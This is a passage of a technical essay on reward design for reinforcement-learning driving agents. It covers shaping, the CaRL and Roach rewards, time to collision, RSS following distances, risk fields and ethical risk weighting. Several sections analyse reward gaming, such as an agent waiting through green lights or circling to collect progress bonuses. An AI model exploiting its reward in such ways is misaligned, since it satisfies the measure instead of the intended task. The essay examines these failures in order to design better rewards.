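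with speeds in m/s. On a clear road the target is 80% of the speed limit. It falls to zero as the car approaches a red light, a stop sign or the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians do not lower it. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the target is 11.1 m/s, so a driver who slows to 5 m/s beside children playing at the kerb earns 0.19 per step instead of 1.

### Lane position, comfort and traffic rules

The same rebuilt reward includes a lane term, −2 × (distance from the planned route in metres) / 8. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s takes three seconds, or 30 steps, to pass a cyclist. Moving 1.5 m to the side lowers the total reward by 11.25 points, while moving 0.5 m lowers it by 3.75. The agent therefore loses 7.5 points for the extra metre of room, not much less than the collision penalty of 11 points at that speed. It still has a reason to leave room, but mainly because a collision would end the drive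 and with it all later rewards, and few of those are left near the end of a route.

A penalty on changing lanes has a similar fault. Knox and colleagues found one in a 2019 highway agent and object that it discourages moving away from road users who behave unpredictably. If a car in the next lane starts to swerve, a sensible driver moves over before any collision, but the reward function penalises the lane change.

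Lane terms also carry over any mistakes made by the program that chooses the lane. Roach, a widely used reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA, follows a route that changes lanes at fixed points. Its training drives end if the car strays 3.5 m from the chosen lane. If another vehicle occupies the target lane at one of those points, the car has to stop on the highway and wait. Jaeger and colleagues report that Roach often failed to stop and hit the other vehicle.

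For comfort, designers usually penalise strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or large steering angles. Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard that designers could adopt; the existing industrial standard measures vibrations that reach a passenger's spine. Nine of the papers they reviewed leave comfort out, and two penalise hard braking, even though it is the right response when a child runs into the road.

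Jaeger and colleagues multiply the car's reward by 1 − 0.5 · n/6, where n is the number of comfort limits, out of six, that the car exceeds. For nuPlan they took the limits from human driving and allow deceleration up to 4.05 m/s². Braking at 9 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² both exceed that limit, so an emergency stop reduces the reward little more than a clumsy one. For CARLA they had no human reference and allow 20 m/s², roughly twice what a road car can achieve, so the term hardly constrains braking there. They acknowledge that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

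Limits on acceleration also miss some of what passengers dislike. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would, so the passenger briefly doesn't know whether the driver has seen the obstacle. This frightens the passenger even if the stop is safe. Passenger surveys could record that fear, but they rely on biased self-reports and would be a nuisance after every ride.

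Traffic rules look easier to score, at least when they set a numerical limit. Jaeger and colleagues multiply the reward for progress by a factor that falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Under a limit of 50 km/h, a car at 54 km/h travels 8% farther per second but receives only half the reward for that distance, so speeding lowers its reward. Red lights are harder to score because a fixed penalty for entering the junction does not distinguish a driver who edges forward to let an ambulance through from one who races across. In the nuPlan recordings, human drivers regularly appear to cross red lights and stop lines, partly because of labelling errors, so Jaeger and colleagues left both rules out of their nuPlan reward.

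Knox and colleagues considered using legal penalties as the reward. But these include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. They also differ by region and leave out the harm an offence does to other people.

### Hints and outcomes

Many of these terms are reward shaping because they reward habits of good drivers, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, rather than outcomes of the drive, such as arrival, time taken, injuries, damage and fuel used. Knox and colleagues quote advice from two standard textbooks that designers should specify the desired outcomes and let the agent find out how to achieve them. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, and that two more arguably did.

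Outcomes can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, including acceleration that would avoid a crash. But if the weights are right, the fuel penalty is tiny compared with the crash penalty, and people would accept any trade-off the agent makes between them. Lane centring has no value of its own, so nobody gains when an agent gives up some safety to stay nearer the centre line.

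Shaping is easier to control if designers state it separately from the reward for outcomes. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight stated it separately. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one discussed the harm it did. In that paper, racing cars were rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track, so they missed the fastest line. Five of the eight did not report the return that their agents achieved. Without it, readers can't tell whether an agent crashed because it learned poorly or because the reward function was flawed.

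All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues tuned their reward weights by trial and error. Weights tuned this way suit the algorithm, roads and length of training that the designers used. If the designers then train the final agent for longer, it may find behaviour that no test run revealed. The weights also favour the algorithm used for tuning, which makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms that designers keep separate, and for changes that correct how the reward function measures an outcome.

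### Shaping that cancels out

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

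The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each is added when the car reaches the state and subtracted when the car leaves it. If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy receives that amount from the same starting point, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. It only moves some of the reward to earlier steps, where the agent can learn from it sooner.

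For example, a 300 m route might have points A, B, C and D at 100 m intervals, with a potential equal to minus the remaining distance in hundreds of metres, so −3, −2, −1 and 0. Without discounting, a car that drives straight from A to D earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A car that goes from A to B, circles back to A and then completes the route also earns 3, from 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. With a plain progress bonus of 1 for every 100 m towards the destination and no penalty for moving away, the second car would earn 4 and the first would still earn 3.

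| Drive | Potential-based shaping | Plain progress bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the destination | 3 | 3 |
| One lap of the first block on the way | 3 | 4 |
| Ten laps on the way | 3 | 13 |

With the plain bonus, circling increases the car's total reward whenever the bonus from a lap exceeds the penalties for time and fuel. If there are no such penalties and the drive has no time limit, the car never reaches its destination under the best policy.

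The route-progress reward ℓ(t − 1) − ℓ(t) is negative when the car moves away from its goal, so driving laps earns nothing overall. It differs from potential-based shaping only in how it treats the end of a drive. In the CARLA reward of 2017, a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route keeps 500 points for progress, while a parked car gets none. If the potential were set to zero when the drive ends, the last step before the crash would add the other 500. Crashing, arriving and staying parked until time runs out would then all earn 1,000 points. The progress term would no longer favour crashing over staying parked, so even a small collision penalty would make crashing score lower. The designers would need a separate reward for arriving, because the shaping would give the car no more in total for arriving than for staying parked.

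### A ride that stops halfway

Progress along the route can be a poor measure even without loopholes. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services under a reward equal to the share of the route completed. One always stops halfway and scores 0.5 per trip. The other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, so it also averages 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels for their own commute.

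Rewarding the square of the completed share of the trip would give the two different values, 0.25 and 0.5. But it would still reward being stranded halfway more than never leaving home, and Knox and colleagues suspect that passengers are usually worst off when they end up far from both home and their destination. The value of getting part of the way also depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack.

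### Adding terms or multiplying them

When a reward function adds its terms together, a car can earn reward for one term while failing at another. Roach receives a reward for matching a target speed. At a red light the target speed is zero, so Roach earns the full speed reward for standing still. Jaeger and colleagues saw it learn to remain stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

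The speed formula from their Think2Drive rebuild shows why an agent can earn more by waiting through a green light than by driving on. Suppose a light is green for 10 s and red for 50 s, the speed limit is 30 km/h and each step lasts 0.1 s. The target speed on green is 6.67 m/s, so a stationary car earns 0.11 per step on green and 1 per step on red. Waiting through the whole minute earns 11 + 500 = 511 points, while driving on at the target speed earns 600. But an agent that still crashes at one junction in five, and loses the minute's reward when it does, can expect only 480 from driving, so it does better to wait.

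If the reward is instead progress multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for driving quality, the agent earns nothing by standing still, whether the light is red or green. Driving on for a minute covers 400 m, which is worth 40 points on a 1 km route worth 100 in total. If the agent crashes at one junction in five, its expected reward is 32 points, under the same assumption about what a crash forfeits, so it has a reason to practise driving even while it still drives badly.

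Multiplying the progress reward by a comfort factor does little to penalise a car that brakes violently to a halt. The car makes no progress at the end of the manoeuvre, so there is little or no reward to reduce. Designers have to make such penalties continue after the braking ends.

### CaRL

The agent that Jaeger and colleagues trained, also called CaRL, uses this reward:

r = RC × ∏p − T.

RC is the percentage of the route completed in the current step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is a penalty at the end of the drive. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the agent can't collect unlimited reward by circling or waiting. In CARLA the penalties are as follows.

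| Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collision or red-light violation | Drive ends, T = 1 |
| Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying 30 m from the route, standing for 90 s | Drive ends, T = 0 |
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor 0 |
| Leaving the lane centre outside junctions | Factor falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
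| Predicted collision within one second | Factor 0.5 for 50 s |
| Exceeding n of six comfort limits | Factor 1 − 0.5 · n/6 for 50 s |

Jaeger and colleagues say that the reward specifies what to do and leaves open how to do it. That is true of route completion, but the lane-centre factor is shaping in Knox and colleagues' sense. Without it, the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes. With it, a lane change that takes 40 m loses the agent the reward for about 20 m of progress, or 2 of the 100 points, even when the agent is moving away from danger.

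CaRL's reward can also, oddly, penalize a near miss more than a crash. At the car's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a near miss halves the reward for the next 228 m, which loses about 11 points, while a crash 10 m before the destination loses 2. A car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points and a parked car has none, so the reward ranks the crash above staying parked and fails the survey's comparison. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the agent would not learn from early crashes to stay parked.

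They compared this reward with Roach's, which adds many terms, using the same PPO settings. They mainly varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples PPO averages for each update. Larger mini-batches let designers spread data collection over more computers. The scores are CARLA driving scores out of 100, which multiply route completion by a penalty for infractions, and are shown with their spread across five training runs.

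| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, where it received the rewards for position and orientation but lost most of the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more samples removes noise that would otherwise help the policy escape such a local optimum. Slow learning may also be part of the explanation, because a mini-batch four times as large means a quarter as many updates for the same number of samples. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

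The best results for the two rewards differ by only four points, 38 against 34. Scale made a much larger difference: CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64 with a wider view of the road and 300 million samples instead of 10 million. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and the Think2Drive rebuild scored 7. Better PPO settings alone raised Roach's score to 34, and Jaeger and colleagues report no run of Roach's reward at 300 million samples. The simple reward made the large run possible in their set-up, but it is unknown how much of CaRL's 42-point lead over the original Roach settings is due to the reward. A rule-based planner that receives advance information about each hazard still did better, scoring 73.

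On nuPlan, the reward made the agent aggressive, because test drives always last 15 s and a car that completed its route early had nothing left to gain by driving safely. Jaeger and colleagues therefore reserved 60 of the 100 points for avoiding crashes and other violations that end the simulation, and spread these points evenly over the 15 s. This also reverses the ranking of the crash and the parked car. A car that stands still throughout now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through the time and the route earns 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6. Driving still scores higher than parking on average, as long as the car crashes in fewer than about four drives in five.

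CaRL scored 91.3 against replayed traffic and 90.6 against reactive traffic, higher than any other purely learned planner in the comparison. The best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92.8 and 92.1.

### A multiplicative reward for recorded driving

In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) apply a similar reward to recorded driving. Their agent learns from about 740,000 short stretches of the nuPlan recordings, without any practice in a simulator. The reward for each 0.1 s step is progress along the route, multiplied by factors for staying on the road, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort. The comfort factor is always at least 0.5 and the others at least 0.1, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress without turning it negative. Two further penalties are subtracted from the product when the car is about to leave the road or has a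 time to collision below 0.95 s.

The agent plans 3.2 s at a time. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than 0.5 m, the return for the whole plan becomes −5 and the agent receives no later reward. If a step at the speed limit earns 1 point, a faultless plan earns 32 points before discounting. A car that completes one faultless plan and crashes during the next therefore finishes with 27 points, far more than a parked car would earn.

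The reward also counts backward movement as zero, so a car that reversed and drove the same stretch again would be rewarded twice. Signed progress prevents this by subtracting backward movement. The problem is unlikely to matter here, because training keeps the agent's plans close to those of the recorded drivers.

Selim and colleagues tested the reward on three nuPlan test sets, each with replayed and reactive traffic. Compared with behavioural cloning on the same network and data, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the score in four of the six settings and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 0.3 points. The average gain rose to 2.2 points when they added a penalty, separate from the reward function, for plans that fit badly with the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic. On the nuPlan test set that CaRL also used, the finished agent matched CaRL's 91.3 in replayed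 traffic but scored 84.3 in reactive traffic, where CaRL, which had trained in both kinds, scored 90.6.

### Training on the benchmark's own score

If a benchmark already combines safety, progress and comfort in one number, designers can use that number as the reward, but this brings back the problem of adding terms together. NAVSIM's score, PDMS, still gives 0.58 to a stationary car that could have moved on, because it adds progress to time to collision and comfort. PDMS's successor, EPDMS, includes lane-keeping and extra comfort checks, but a stationary car passes those too.

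The nuPlan score averages progress, time to collision, the speed limit and comfort with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2, so a stationary car still gets 11/16, or 0.69, on this part of the score. A separate factor penalizes cars that get stuck. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL with twice as many samples, on a reward that adds the four terms in the same proportions. It scored 93.9 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, about 2.5 points higher than the first version and above PDM-Closed in both.

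The driving did not become safer by the benchmark's measure. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 97.4 to 97.2 in replayed traffic and stayed at 97.1 in reactive traffic. The comfort score rose from 89 to 97 in replayed traffic and accounts for about half of the improvement in the weighted average, although it has the smallest weight. Smoother driving is an improvement, but someone who sees only the total score could mistake it for an improvement in safety.

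Jaeger and colleagues advise against this reward for general use. In early experiments it made driving in CARLA worse because the agent learned to stand still. It works in nuPlan partly because each drive starts at the recorded human's speed, so the agent can't avoid driving, and because replayed cars may hit the agent if it stops.

A high nuPlan score is also weak evidence that a planner drives as well as a person. In replayed traffic, the recorded human trajectory scores 96.4 if the simulated car follows it exactly, but 93.5 with nuPlan's standard steering and speed controller, slightly less than the tuned CaRL. In reactive traffic it scores about 82, because the other cars no longer move as they did when the human drove and the recorded trajectory can't adjust to them.

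Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, list several recent systems that fine-tune an imitation-trained policy on NAVSIM's score with a method called GRPO. For each scene, GRPO samples a group of candidate trajectories, scores them, and turns each score R into an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

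This makes the credit for standing still depend on the other candidates in the group. If four candidates score 1, 0.58, 0 and 0, the faultless drive gets an advantage of 1.43 and the stationary one 0.44. If the group contains no good drive and the scores are 0.58, 0, 0 and 0, the stationary candidate gets 1.73, more than the faultless drive got in the first group. Fine-tuning on PDMS can therefore teach a policy to stop in difficult scenes, where it rarely finds a safe way through. Stopping may be right at a blind junction but wrong in a live motorway lane.

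Chen and colleagues object instead that NAVSIM's other road users do not react, so the score can't reflect how traffic would respond to the chosen trajectory. Their method also compares groups of candidates in simulated futures, but it adds a second training signal from collisions and rule violations when the policy drives in a reactive simulator. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA-based benchmark, they report that this method improved three types of policy more than the other fine-tuning methods they tried. When they examined the parts of the method separately, the second signal substantially improved the measures that depend most on interaction with other road users.

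## Measuring risk before a collision happens

If a reward function contains only a collision penalty, an agent that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres gets the same reward as one that leaves two metres. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore recommend adding a term that penalises risk at every step, before any contact. Close calls are much more common than crashes, so this term also gives the agent more to learn from. The term helps only if its measure of risk rises in the situations that lead to crashes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubt that one popular measure, the number of times a human safety driver has to take over from a test car, does so. They argue that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases.

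### Time to collision

For two cars in one lane, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = s / (v_r − v_f),

where s is the gap, v_r the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the two never meet and the TTC is infinite. Abouelazm and colleagues describe rewards in which the penalty is zero while the TTC stays above a threshold. Below the threshold the penalty is either constant or equal to 1/TTC, so that it grows as the time runs out.

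Two cars driving 10 m apart at 20 m/s (72 km/h) have an infinite TTC, so the rear driver receives no penalty for tailgating. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² half a second later, they collide 1.8 seconds after the front car starts braking, with a closing speed of 34 km/h. *Vision Zero* (2019) gives a more extreme case. If an emergency braking system reacts at a TTC of 2 seconds and the rear car is only 0.01 m/s faster, the system does nothing until the gap shrinks to 2 cm, so driving 3 cm behind another car at 36 km/h counts as safe.

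A TTC threshold can also penalise good driving. If a driver brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a queue, the car is 4 m from the queue when its speed drops to 10 km/h, which gives a TTC of 1.4 seconds. A threshold of 2 seconds would therefore penalise this stop but not the tailgating. The threshold of 0.95 seconds that Selim and colleagues use avoids this false alarm.

Time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's speed, does reflect the tailgating, because it is only half a second in that case. But it ignores the speed of the car ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from a stationary vehicle, has a seemingly comfortable headway of 2 seconds, yet it must immediately brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time. A reward function that uses headway therefore needs TTC as well.

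### A safe distance for the worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. They assume that the car ahead may brake hard at any moment. A car boxed in by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

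*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the safe following distance as

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f).

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f from the start. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

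With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car ahead, the distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m.

People usually follow more closely. Driving instructors commonly teach a gap of two seconds, which is 40 m at this speed, but many drivers in dense traffic keep closer to one second. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) cites several studies in which drivers' preferred headway hardly changed with speed above 10 m/s, whereas the RSS headway rises steadily with the parameters above.

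| Speed of both cars | RSS distance | RSS headway | Gap at one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 16 m | 1.6 s | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 2.2 s | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 83 m | 2.8 s | 30 m |

If cars are 5 m long and travel at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 2,900 cars an hour at one-second gaps and about 1,500 at the RSS distance. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) warns against assuming that the car ahead can brake like a race car, because the larger gaps would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. The assumption about the rear car's brakes matters just as much. If that car can reliably brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls from 43 m to 14 m, or less than one second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle these braking values with regulators, and *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites research that based them on recorded highway traffic.

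A gap of 43 m also leaves plenty of room for another car to cut in. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of it at the same speed, the gap shrinks to 19 m. The TTC is still infinite, but RSS now requires the rear car to brake until the distance is safe again. Braking at 4 m/s², about the hardest that Jaeger and colleagues count as comfortable on nuPlan, slows it from 72 to about 57 km/h in one second. RSS has a rule against reckless cut-ins, so the other driver may be to blame, but the passengers still feel the braking. Falling back to 43 m delays the car by only about 1.2 seconds, but another driver can then cut into the gap.

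*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars that obey the RSS rules for following do not collide. Such a proof depends on assumed values, including how hard each car can brake. If ice limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 43 m to 62 m.

Comparing stopping distances can also miss a collision that happens while both vehicles are still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies a case in which this happens, where the rear car is faster and has better brakes. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and no acceleration during that time, the formula gives a minimum gap of 21.3 m. But the car closes 23.5 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so from that gap it hits the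 lorry, even though it would have stopped short of the lorry's final position.

### The driver's risk field

TTC and the RSS following distance each describe one pair of vehicles. To cover bends, narrow lanes and parked cars as well, Kolekar and colleagues use a risk field, which assigns a number to every point on the road ahead. The number represents the driver's belief about how likely the car is to be at that point in the next few seconds. For a point at distance s along the predicted path and distance d to the side of it, the value is

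z = p(s − v·t_la)² · exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = (m + k|δ|)s + c.

Here v is the car's speed and δ is its steering angle. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at a distance of v·t_la. It gets wider in bends, and the factor k can differ between the inside and outside of the bend.

| Parameter | What it determines | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| t_la | Reach of the field, in seconds | 3.5 |
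| p | How steeply the field rises towards the car | 0.0064 |
| c | Width at the car, in metres | 0.5 |
| m | Widening with distance on a straight road | 0.001 |
| k₁ | Extra widening on the inside of a bend | 0 |
| k₂ | Extra widening on the outside of a bend | 1.38 |

A second map assigns each grid point a cost of 0 in the car's own lane, 500 beyond the lane boundary and 2,500 on another car. The perceived risk C is the sum of field value times cost over all grid points. While C is below a threshold, the model accelerates towards its desired speed. Above the threshold, it first looks for a steering angle that brings C back down, and it brakes if there is none. The model doesn't minimise C, so it can drift within its lane as people do instead of holding the centre line.

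The field assigns a high risk to tailgating even when both cars travel at the same speed. At 20 m/s, a grid point on a car 10 m ahead contributes 23 × 2,500, or about 58,000, far above the threshold of 3,000 for normal driving. A single grid point reaches that threshold at a gap of about 56 m, which is even longer than the RSS distance. Kolekar and colleagues found that their model kept a longer headway than the average driver in the on-road study they used for comparison.

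The model's parameters were fitted to one 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times in his normal style and ten times in a faster style. To reproduce the faster style, the model kept the same risk field but used a higher risk threshold of 5,200, a higher desired speed and stronger acceleration. Its speed and position mostly stayed within two standard deviations of the driver's. The model was then compared with published studies of seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars, car following and overtaking. Like the drivers in those studies, it cut tight bends more than wide ones, slowed down on narrow roads and moved away from parked cars.

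This comparison covered the direction of each effect, not its size or the exact paths, so it is modest evidence that the model drives like a human. The model also makes mistakes that few people would. It stays partly in the other lane after overtaking because an empty lane carries almost no cost. It speeds up at junctions because there is more free road and no cost for traffic it can't detect. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding costs for such places by hand, and they leave uncertainty about other vehicles' movements to later versions.

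Other models place the uncertainty or the danger elsewhere. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, two simulated drivers at a merge each have probabilistic beliefs about the other's plans and their own risk threshold. They keep larger gaps at higher speeds, although no rule in the model requires this. *Research on a driving risk model for urban tunnel* attaches a risk field to each vehicle and multiplies the vehicle's kinetic energy field by a risk factor for its driver.

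### Turning risk into a graded penalty

A designer can turn any of these measures into a penalty. With the driver's risk field, for example, the agent could lose w · max(0, C − C_t) at each step, where C is the risk, C_t the threshold and w a weight. The agent could then drive slightly off-centre without a penalty as long as the risk stayed below C_t, which a lane-centre penalty would not allow.

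A simpler graded penalty depends only on distance. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) subtract e^−(δ − δ₀) from the reward for each vehicle in the agent's lane, where δ is the distance to that vehicle in metres and δ₀ is the minimum safe distance. The penalty is 1 at the minimum safe distance and falls below 0.01 within another 5 m. It therefore discourages the last few metres of approach but has almost no effect before that, even at motorway speeds.

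Li and colleagues' automated-parking agent combines a distance field with the penalty for predicted collisions described earlier. Each point on the ground has the value √(D/1 m), capped at 1, where D is its distance from the nearest obstacle. For each action, the reward is the lowest value along the car's outline during the movement minus the lowest value before it. Moving 12 cm closer to a wall gives a reward of −0.06 if the car starts 100 cm away, and −0.2 if it starts 16 cm away.

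This reward is never positive, because the movement includes the starting position. A car gets no reward for backing away from the wall, and it is penalised again if it returns. The term therefore isn't potential-based shaping, and it can discourage the repeated back-and-forth movements that a tight space requires. However, a car that stays 4 cm from the wall receives no further penalty.

The collision rate in ordinary parking spaces rose from 11.5% to 16.5% without the distance term, and to 15% without the term for predicted collisions. With 200 attempts per version, these increases amount to ten and seven collisions, which could be due to chance. Removing the distance term had a clearer effect on successful parking, lowering the success rate from 83.5% to 73.5%.

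Penalties that add up over time can favour faster driving. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points for every 0.1 s step it spends beside a cyclist, over a stretch of 10 m relative to the bicycle. It loses 1 point if it passes 10 m/s faster than the cyclist and 2 points if it passes 5 m/s faster, although the slower pass is safer. Designers can avoid this by penalising only the highest risk during the manoeuvre, or by making the penalty grow with relative speed.

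### Expected harm and the worst cases

So far, none of the measures directly states how much damage a collision would do. Expected harm does. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds up the results:

E[H] = Σ pᵢhᵢ.

Suppose one manoeuvre has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 10, such as a scrape at walking pace, and another has a 0.01% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. Both have an expected harm of 0.1, so a reward function that subtracts expected harm penalises them equally.

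Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them. It is the average harm over a chosen share α of the worst cases, and designers can compute it as

CVaR_α = min over c of { c + E[max(0, H − c)] / α }.

For the first manoeuvre, every case in the worst 0.1% has harm 10, so the average is 10. For the second, one tenth of the cases in its worst 0.1% have harm 1,000 and the rest have none, so the average is 100.

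| Cases included | 1% chance of harm 10 | 0.01% chance of harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Worst 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |

Choosing α therefore matters as much as choosing CVaR. At α = 1%, the two manoeuvres still have the same CVaR. A smaller α gives the rare disaster more weight but makes CVaR harder to estimate. In 10,000 simulated drives, there is a 37% chance that the disaster never occurs, in which case the second manoeuvre would appear to carry no risk.

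It is debatable whether the rare disaster should count for more, since both manoeuvres cause about 100,000 units of harm over a million drives. If the harm scale already reflects how much worse a death is than a scrape, CVaR adds an extra aversion to disasters that needs its own justification. One possible justification is that small probabilities are hard to estimate. If the true chance of the disaster is 0.05% rather than 0.01%, its expected harm is five times as large. Another possible guide is people's attitudes to such risks, which researchers try to infer from how they drive.

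### Dividing risk among road users

Expected harm also doesn't specify who bears the risk. A car can often protect its passengers by passing closer to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs the risk to each person separately. At each time step, it estimates every road user's risk on each candidate path. It doesn't use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but a reward function could include the same terms as the planner's cost function.

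A neural network predicts where the others will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives a collision probability p for every moment of a path. Harm H depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B at angle α, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

If a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s hits the back of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. Geisslinger and colleagues convert this change into a harm value H between 0 and 1, which is the probability of a serious injury estimated from US crash reports. They use separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The models account for the area of impact but not for age, sex or property damage. A person's risk on a path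 is the highest value at any moment of p × H, where p is the probability of a collision, so a slow pass doesn't count as riskier just because it takes longer.

The planner then computes the cost of the risks R₁ to Rₙ on each path from four principles:

- Total risk: J_B is the average of all the risks.
- Equality: J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- Worst harm: J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
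- Responsibility: J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who create the danger themselves, by a share r of less than 1.

The combined cost is

J_risk = w_B(J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

Someone who breaks a traffic rule or could rear-end the car ahead gets a larger r. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r because their vehicles bring more risk into traffic. As printed, the formula for J_R adds up the discounts without dividing by the number of road users. In a scene with four people, the cost would then fall as the risk rose for anyone with an r above 0.25. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly want to rule this out, so the division is probably missing by mistake.

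The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. If no path meets the limit, the planner minimises J_risk alone, ignoring travel time and comfort.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the other road users did not react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both risk-aware planners produced lower risks than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the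 selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less.

The simulated accidents only partly support this, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues point to the small number of accidents and errors in the risk model as possible reasons. The ethical planner's advantage is therefore clearest in its own risk estimates, which it minimises. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the same planner and focuses on better predicting where other road users will go.

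Equal weights can also make the planner choose a path that endangers the passenger without helping the cyclist. Suppose one path exposes the passenger to no risk and the cyclist to a risk of 0.3%, while another exposes each of them to 0.3%. The first path scores 0.15 for average risk and 0.3 for inequality, a total of 0.45. The second scores 0.3 for average risk and 0 for inequality. If the paths are otherwise equal, the planner chooses the second because its total is lower. This can happen whenever the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk.

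Designers who apply the principle of worst harm need to set a probability below which a collision no longer counts as possible, because the predictions follow a normal distribution, which gives even absurd positions a tiny probability. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public debate and user studies. They also concede that no algorithm can fully judge responsibility, because a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker.

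### Risk as a price or as a limit

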